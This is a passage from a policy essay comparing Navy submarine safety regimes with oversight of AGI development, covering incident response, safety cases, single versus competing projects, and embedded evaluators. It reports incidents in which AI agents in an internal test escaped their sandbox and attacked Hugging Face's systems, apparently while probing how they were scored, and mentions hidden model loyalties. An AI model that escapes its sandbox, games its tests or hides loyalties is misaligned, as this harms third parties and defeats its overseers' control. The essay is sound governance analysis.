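3. Within 24 hours, SUBSAFE's limit for a first report, the project's leaders and board receive a written account. Managers ask where else the same weakness might exist and stop every run that uses the same kind of sandbox.
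4. Investigators look for causes in the design, the procedures, the equipment and the actions of the staff. The scoring may have rewarded the agent for finding a way around the task, or somebody may have left that type of test unmonitored.
5. Before the test restarts, engineers must show that they have closed the gap. A separate team tries to get out using the most capable model available. The technical staff then present a safety case, and the board needs a supermajority to approve it.
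6. Some months later, an auditor checks that the corrections are still in place.

Hastings-Woodhouse admits that an employee could sabotage the project by abusing the power in step 2. She thinks the risk is acceptable because any pause longer than about an hour would need approval from someone more senior.

In the break-in at Hugging Face, by contrast, OpenAI's staff could not stop the attack because they didn't know about it. OpenAI and METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, both reported on the incident in August 2026. Agents in an internal OpenAI security test had evaded their isolation and entered Hugging Face's systems. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on July 16, but OpenAI did not realize until July 20 that its own agents had probably carried it out. OpenAI later concluded that safeguards must work as fast as the agents do.

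Once OpenAI knew of the fault, it paused the use of frontier models in its research clusters for jobs that could run code or use tools to reach the internet, then reviewed individual jobs before letting them resume. In August it also announced a two-week pause in RL training for its latest models intended for release. It held back its largest planned run while it tested smaller ones for evidence that the model and the safeguards behaved as expected. NR would also ask where else the fault might exist.

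The biggest difference was who approved the restart. OpenAI chose the standards, gathered the evidence and decided that it was good enough. METR investigated the agents' behavior but had no vote. Under SUBSAFE, an office independent of the program manager would have had to agree, and in Hastings-Woodhouse's project, most of the board would have had to as well.

OpenAI also now requires a team to pause the activity if it can't establish within 30 minutes that an alert about a critical security boundary is false. This rule puts the burden of proof on the people who want to continue, much as SUBSAFE does when a record is missing.

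The monitors caught the September event quickly, and OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*. Training resumed on October 1 with the models cut off from the internet, as the Russian outlet The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель* reported. The quick detection was progress, but the event exposed a second escape route after a summer spent strengthening the first set of barriers. The earlier corrections had not covered every weakness of the same general type.

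NR's categories of cause also have no obvious place for an agent that pursues something nobody asked for. METR thought the agents in July were mainly trying to learn how the test was scored. OpenAI proposes to penalize models that exploit their tests, but Hastings-Woodhouse warns that hasty fixes for bad behavior can teach a model to deceive, which isn't a risk when the fix is a larger label on a fuse panel.

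### Now, or only for mature technology?

People who want to adopt these practices immediately can cite the incidents of 2026. The UK's AI Security Institute thinks AI progress has outpaced several methods of managing risk, and that risks now arise during development, before release. Its *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) invites companies to help develop better methods, which could later become formal standards. The institute isn't trying to make them compulsory, whereas SUBSAFE's requirements are written into the builder's contract.

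The Navy's history also supports starting safety work early. The Navy created SUBSAFE without knowing exactly why Thresher had sunk, and Rickover began writing standards for naval reactors before any such reactor existed. In both cases, however, the Navy could rely on well-understood physics and metallurgy.

Critics worry that copied practices will turn into ritual. If researchers have to complete a checklist that has little to do with the real danger, they may learn that signatures don't matter, which is how normalization of deviance starts. Changing habits also takes time. A hospital group in Iowa reported that it took about nine years to eliminate serious safety events by adopting high-reliability methods. Hospitals repeat the same procedures and usually find out quickly when one goes wrong. An AGI project might have to change faster, with fewer chances to learn.

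*Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now* (Westover, 2026) makes the most detailed argument against relying on safety cases. Westover thinks nobody yet knows, even in theory, how to show convincingly that a model capable of serious harm is safe. Assessors would have to use unprincipled judgment while companies pressed them to approve, and dangerous work would probably continue with their approval. Companies might also avoid tests that could reveal bad behavior. The Navy has the same problem when a sailor hides a mistake because he fears the consequences.

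Westover also objects that a safety case for one model doesn't cover other dangers, such as spies stealing the recipe for making it. He wants the government to restrict AI development now, while scientists learn how to assess the risks. It could, for instance, forbid companies from using any model less than six months old for AI research.

Hastings-Woodhouse agrees that nobody can yet write a full safety case for a much more advanced model, but she concludes that a project that requires one must pause if nobody can provide it. Westover expects the assessors to give in and grant approval. They therefore disagree partly about whether people will refuse approval when the evidence is poor and waiting has serious downsides.

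The Navy has a mixed record of keeping uncertified submarines in port. It kept USS Boise at the pier for years but sent USS Scorpion to sea uncertified. OpenAI's pauses so far have lasted days or weeks, so they don't show what would happen if a safety case required the company to stop for a year.

| Rank | Feature | How far AI development meets the Navy's conditions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Fault reporting | Mostly: agents leave detailed records, though nobody can always explain the cause |
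| 2 | Written dissent | Mostly: large decisions are definite enough to dispute, but legal protection is uncertain |
| 3 | Technical authority | Partly: a safety office can enforce clear rules, but has no specification for a safe model |
| 4 | Training and selection | A little: drills and replays work, but experts haven't agreed on what people should know |
| 5 | Certification on evidence | Partly for sandboxes and stop systems, hardly at all for a model's aims |

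This ranking is a judgment, and the top two features are close. Fault reporting comes first because companies already do it in some form and each report can improve the other four features. Dissent might deserve first place in a project whose staff fear their leaders, because those staff would leave the most important faults out of their reports.

Certification comes last, although SUBSAFE certification may be the most impressive part of the Navy's system. Incomplete training is usually better than none, but a certificate that people wrongly trust could be worse than none, because they would take risks they would otherwise avoid. An AGI project should probably certify its sandboxes and stop systems first, and state on the certificate that it does not cover the model's aims.

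## Whether these features require a single AGI project

Competing companies already report some faults and have begun to write safety cases, so neither practice requires a monopoly. Supporters of consolidation must show that a single project would do both much better. They can point to four possible advantages: the project would have no domestic rival, one office would see every fault, one standard would apply everywhere, and leaders could halt all work and couldn't blame a competitor if they chose not to.

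### Racing and stopping

A company that pauses to work on safety may lose its lead. Suppose three American laboratories are within a month of one another and six months ahead of the best Chinese one. The leader can pause for about a month before an American rival passes it. A merged project could spend all six months on safety, and so could three separate laboratories if somebody had the power to stop them all at once.

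A merged project would still have reasons to hurry. The US Navy had no domestic competitor in nuclear submarines when it sent Thresher to sea, yet the shipyard let the schedule limit its inspection of the joints. Rickover insisted on better joints in his reactor compartment, but the lack of a domestic competitor can't explain that difference, because it applied to the whole submarine.

Foreign rivals would also remain. Hastings-Woodhouse thinks a government project would probably aim to reach AGI before America's adversaries. She wants its leaders to remain free to abandon that goal if they find they can't build AGI safely. That might be hard after they had told Congress for years that the country had to win.

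Another argument for a single project is that fewer attempts mean fewer chances of disaster. If three projects each had an independent 5 percent chance of building an AI that escaped human control, the chance that at least one would do so would be about 14 percent. A single project would have to be nearly three times as dangerous as each of the three to exceed their combined risk. This is a good argument, but it overstates the difference if the projects use similar methods and would fail for the same reasons. It also assumes that nobody can stop the most dangerous project.

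### Seeing every fault and setting one standard

Merging companies into a single project would make faults easier to see, but a reporting law could provide much of the same benefit. Suppose three companies each have 20 serious incidents a year and tell the others about four of them. Each company then knows about 28 of the 60 incidents, its own 20 and four from each of the others. A single project could know about all 60, if its staff reported them. If a law made each company share 16 of its 20, each would know about 52.

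A common standard spreads both corrections and mistakes quickly. NR could change its rule on shutting off steam within weeks of losing Thresher, but until then its crews had been following a rule that didn't account for the danger. An AGI project with a mistaken theory of how to make models safe could likewise build the mistake into every model.

As a partial remedy, Hastings-Woodhouse proposes giving each approach to safety its own team, because nobody knows which will work, and having the teams compare results regularly. This resembles NR's use of two laboratories and has the same weakness, since one leadership would choose and fund the teams. Competition doesn't guarantee variety either. For example, OpenAI and Anthropic both accidentally let graders see their models' reasoning.

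A single project couldn't blame a competitor, but it could blame a contractor, its budget or a foreign threat. Separate companies can meet Rickover's test if each names one person responsible for safety.

### Learning from other people's failures

NR's training drew on accidents in programs it did not run, including SL-1, Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Challenger. NASA said this use of outside experience made the training a major contributor to NR's safety record. NASA and the Navy also planned to let their staff join each other's audits and engineering investigations.

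A merger wouldn't necessarily reduce the number of AI accidents available to study. If the merged project did as much work as the separate companies had, it might have as many failures, and its investigators could examine all of them in full. But it would lose examples from systems that other people had designed differently, and fewer competent outsiders could warn it that its own habits were dangerous. The Challenger seminar was useful partly because NR's managers could recognize bad reasoning more easily in another organization than in their own.

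One objection is that competitors may hide their failures, so other projects can't learn from them. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that California has sued OpenAI, and that the state's attorney general says the attack on Hugging Face was one of 80 incidents showing a loss of control. No court has tested that claim yet. In September OpenAI published only six reports of worrying model behavior, although the state may be counting different kinds of events.

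But a single owner can also hide failures, and perhaps more easily. The Soviet government kept the 1985 reactor explosion at Chazhma Bay secret for years. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on its systems before OpenAI knew that its own agents were responsible. If both companies had belonged to one secret project, the public might never have heard about the attack.

Other companies could learn from the incident because it became public. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that every frontier company should act as if the incident had happened to it, and acknowledged that Anthropic had experienced similar but less severe incidents. A single national project could still study old accidents, other industries and whatever foreign projects disclosed. If the single project were worldwide, it would have no other current AI projects to study.

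### The debate over one project or several

The fullest public discussion of this choice is *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), a rough note published by the research organization Forethought. It tentatively concludes that centralizing Western AGI development would probably do more harm than good, because too few people would hold too much power. It also says that anyone very confident that centralization would be good should be less sure.

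Forethought thinks a single project could either reduce or intensify racing. Pooling Western computing power might increase the American lead and give the project more time to pause. However, a large project could become bureaucratic and less inventive, and China might respond by centralizing its own work or blockading Taiwan, which makes most cutting-edge chips. Competition can also improve safety, because companies have reasons to examine one another's systems and to publish safety research that makes them look responsible.

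It is also unclear whether a single project would be more secure. It would have fewer separate systems to defend and probably more government help. But it would be a more tempting target, so attackers might start earlier and try harder. If it grew large enough, it could have more employees and buildings to protect than the separate companies had. Hastings-Woodhouse, citing a RAND report, writes that without government help, private companies may be unable to keep powerful states from stealing their models. The government could help several companies, though it is unclear whether it could protect all of them well enough.

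The comparison with NR fails in one respect, which is that the leaders of a sole AGI project could have much more power than NR's director. The director controls submarines' reactors but doesn't command the submarines, and couldn't use the reactors to run an economy or win an election. Those leaders could have better advice, research and military planning than anyone else in the country. They would also have less reason to sell their best systems, because no competitor would be selling similar ones.

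Forethought worries that such a project could more easily train a model with a secret loyalty, meaning a hidden tendency to serve a particular person or group. With fewer independent experts outside the project, the loyalty would be more likely to go unnoticed. Congress could write limits into the project's charter, but the project might ignore them once it had become powerful enough. Copying NR raises the same concern. A long-serving director, classified standards and an office that enforces its own rules may be acceptable for submarine reactors but would be alarming in an organization that controlled AGI.

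Forethought's conclusion depends partly on its estimate that the chance of disaster from misaligned AI is below 10 percent. Someone who thinks the chance is 50 percent might accept more concentrated power to reduce that risk even modestly. The conclusion also assumes that the government can regulate competing companies well, which Forethought acknowledges could be wrong. The administration's reliance on voluntary promises in 2026 makes that assumption look weaker than it did in 2024.

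Forethought thinks the difference between a good and a bad version of either arrangement matters more than the number of projects. It suggests two compromises:

- A single project could do only the initial large-scale training and the safety testing, then share nearly its best models with private companies that would adapt and sell them.
- Several projects could continue, but each would need a central body's approval before training a significantly more capable model.

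The second compromise would provide a common power to stop work without common ownership.

In January 2026 Forethought also released *The International AGI Project Series*, on whether governments should develop AGI together. Such a project could end the race with foreign developers if every serious competitor joined, but it would worsen the concentration of power and the lack of outsiders. Forethought describes most of the series as work in progress and doesn't plan to continue that line of research.

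### Stopping work without owning it

Four other arrangements could bring in some of the Navy's practices while leaving the companies separate. They differ most in who could stop dangerous work.

| Arrangement | Navy powers it has | Navy powers it lacks | Who can stop work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Industry body with peer inspection | Shared standards and inspectors who know the work | Legal authority and control of budgets | Each company, perhaps under pressure from the others |
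| Licensing regulator | Technical authority over whatever needs a license | Control of design, staff and budgets | The regulator |
| Embedded evaluators | Observers on site who write their own reports | Authority over requirements and approvals | The company |
| White House accord | A promise of internal controls, audits and follow-up by the board | Enforceable technical requirements | The company |

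**An industry body.** The talks between OpenAI, Anthropic and Google about common standards could lead to something like the nuclear industry's Institute of Nuclear Power Operations. Its peer inspections probably improved safety, but a regulator had to shut down the Peach Bottom plant. Peer inspection would also be more awkward for AI companies than for utilities. In 1979 most American utilities had their own territories, so an inspector from another company usually didn't work for a competitor. An OpenAI engineer who inspected Anthropic's training methods could learn secrets worth billions of dollars. The body could hire permanent inspectors instead, though they would gradually lose touch with current work.

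Competition law is another obstacle. Amodei says some kinds of coordination that would help companies slow down are legally difficult and would need government support. A merger of the leading companies would run into the same laws.

**A licensing regulator.** In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), Amodei proposed government oversight in which qualified outsiders would test models for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated AI research that could increase the other risks. According to The Decoder, he also wanted a government agency that could block or withdraw a model, much as the Federal Aviation Administration can ground an unsafe aircraft.

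This is the only one of the four arrangements in which an outsider could refuse permission and enforce the refusal. However, unlike an aircraft, which can't crash before it flies, an AI model can cause harm during training or testing. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during an internal test, so a license needed only for public release would not have prevented the attack. The regulator would also need authority over large training runs and internal use. It would need enough good engineers to know when to refuse, and AI companies could usually pay those engineers more.

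On September 12, 2026, Amodei committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators continuing access much like an employee's. They would check whether the company followed its own safety practices, report incidents and examine how it trained models. According to International Business Times Australia's *Rivals Sam Altman and Elon Musk Rally Behind Dario Amodei's Call*, they would also get desks, badges and company laptops. Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same, but Outlook India's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* notes that he did not endorse Amodei's whole plan, which also called for coordination among companies and governments.

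Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on October 15 that this access had begun for METR, the nonprofit that had investigated the Hugging Face attack. Six METR employees have office space and about the same access as Anthropic's risk assessment teams, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. They cannot see customer data, legally privileged information or the models' design. Anthropic can demand narrow redactions, to which METR can object publicly, but it cannot veto METR's findings. Other evaluators have less freedom; SecureBio, for example, which reviews biological risks, needs Anthropic's approval to publish.

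OpenAI's version, which it announced on November 16, is more limited. It signed agreements with four organizations:

- Apollo Research will have six people there for four months to investigate whether models try to undermine the company's controls.
- METR will look for misaligned behavior in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run and plans to test its monitoring.
- Transluce will spend six weeks on site reviewing OpenAI's own alignment tests.
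- Goodfire will study what happens inside models during training, mainly for OpenAI's researchers.

Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that if an employee whom OpenAI has not approved in advance contacts Apollo, Apollo's staff must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. The founder of another safety research group said that none of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal messages. OpenAI replied that embedded evaluations have no standards yet, that assessors can ask to speak to more people, and that it expects to deepen its relationships with them.

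Apollo also can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. But OpenAI can't demand a redaction just because a finding is unfavorable, and Apollo may explain publicly how the limits affected its work. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of assessors but concludes that the terms fall short of Altman's promise, which seems right. Competition led OpenAI to match Anthropic's pledge the same day, as one would expect from Forethought's argument about safety competition, but not to provide the same access.

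Embedded evaluators resemble the representatives Rickover kept in shipyards and factories, but those representatives reported to him, and he could stop the work. The companies they watched also did not choose them. If METR writes a damning report on a training run, Anthropic or OpenAI can still continue the run. Amodei cites bank supervisors as a precedent, but they work for agencies that can restrict what a bank does.

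The evaluators also have few staff. In 2003 NR had 240 staff in its field offices, while METR has six at Anthropic. For the Hugging Face investigation, two METR employees and another researcher had a total of six days on site. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that they had to give much of the analysis to AI agents, which they said had much worse judgment than human researchers. Mother Jones is not neutral, since its parent company is suing OpenAI, but it was citing the investigators' own report.

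On September 29, 2026, President Trump and leaders of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's preferred name for AI. IANS's *US AI primacy strategy faces oversight gap as reliance on tech firms* describes a one-page document in which each company is asked for internal controls, its own safety staff, outside audits or evaluations, and a board committee to check that problems get fixed.

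This looks a little like SUBSAFE's separation of work from checking, but SUBSAFE is compulsory. The accord is voluntary, though Trump called it morally binding. It may still have some effect. OpenAI says its embedded assessments support its commitments under the accord. Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026) says such promises can gradually shape what people regard as reasonable conduct, even for companies that did not sign.

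Trump later announced a Super Intelligence Force on October 4, and the Justice Department started a similarly named task force on November 5. The task force will pursue foreign agents, criminals and fraudsters who misuse or compromise American AI, according to Engadget's *DOJ just launched something called the Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026). That is a different job from deciding whether a company's next training run is safe.

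The most promising alternative to a monopoly would combine two of these arrangements, with embedded evaluators reporting to a regulator that can stop a training run. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's inspectors at civil power stations do much the same job. SUBSAFE also shows that private companies can meet one strict standard if somebody can reject their work.

Such a regulator would have a lot of power, and companies might capture it or a president might misuse it. But it could only forbid training, and would have no powerful models of its own. It couldn't stop a foreign project, though a single American project couldn't either. The main obstacle is political, because Congress would have to give the regulator its authority. Robles (2026) reported in *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord* that when the accord came out, the vice president praised the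 administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them.
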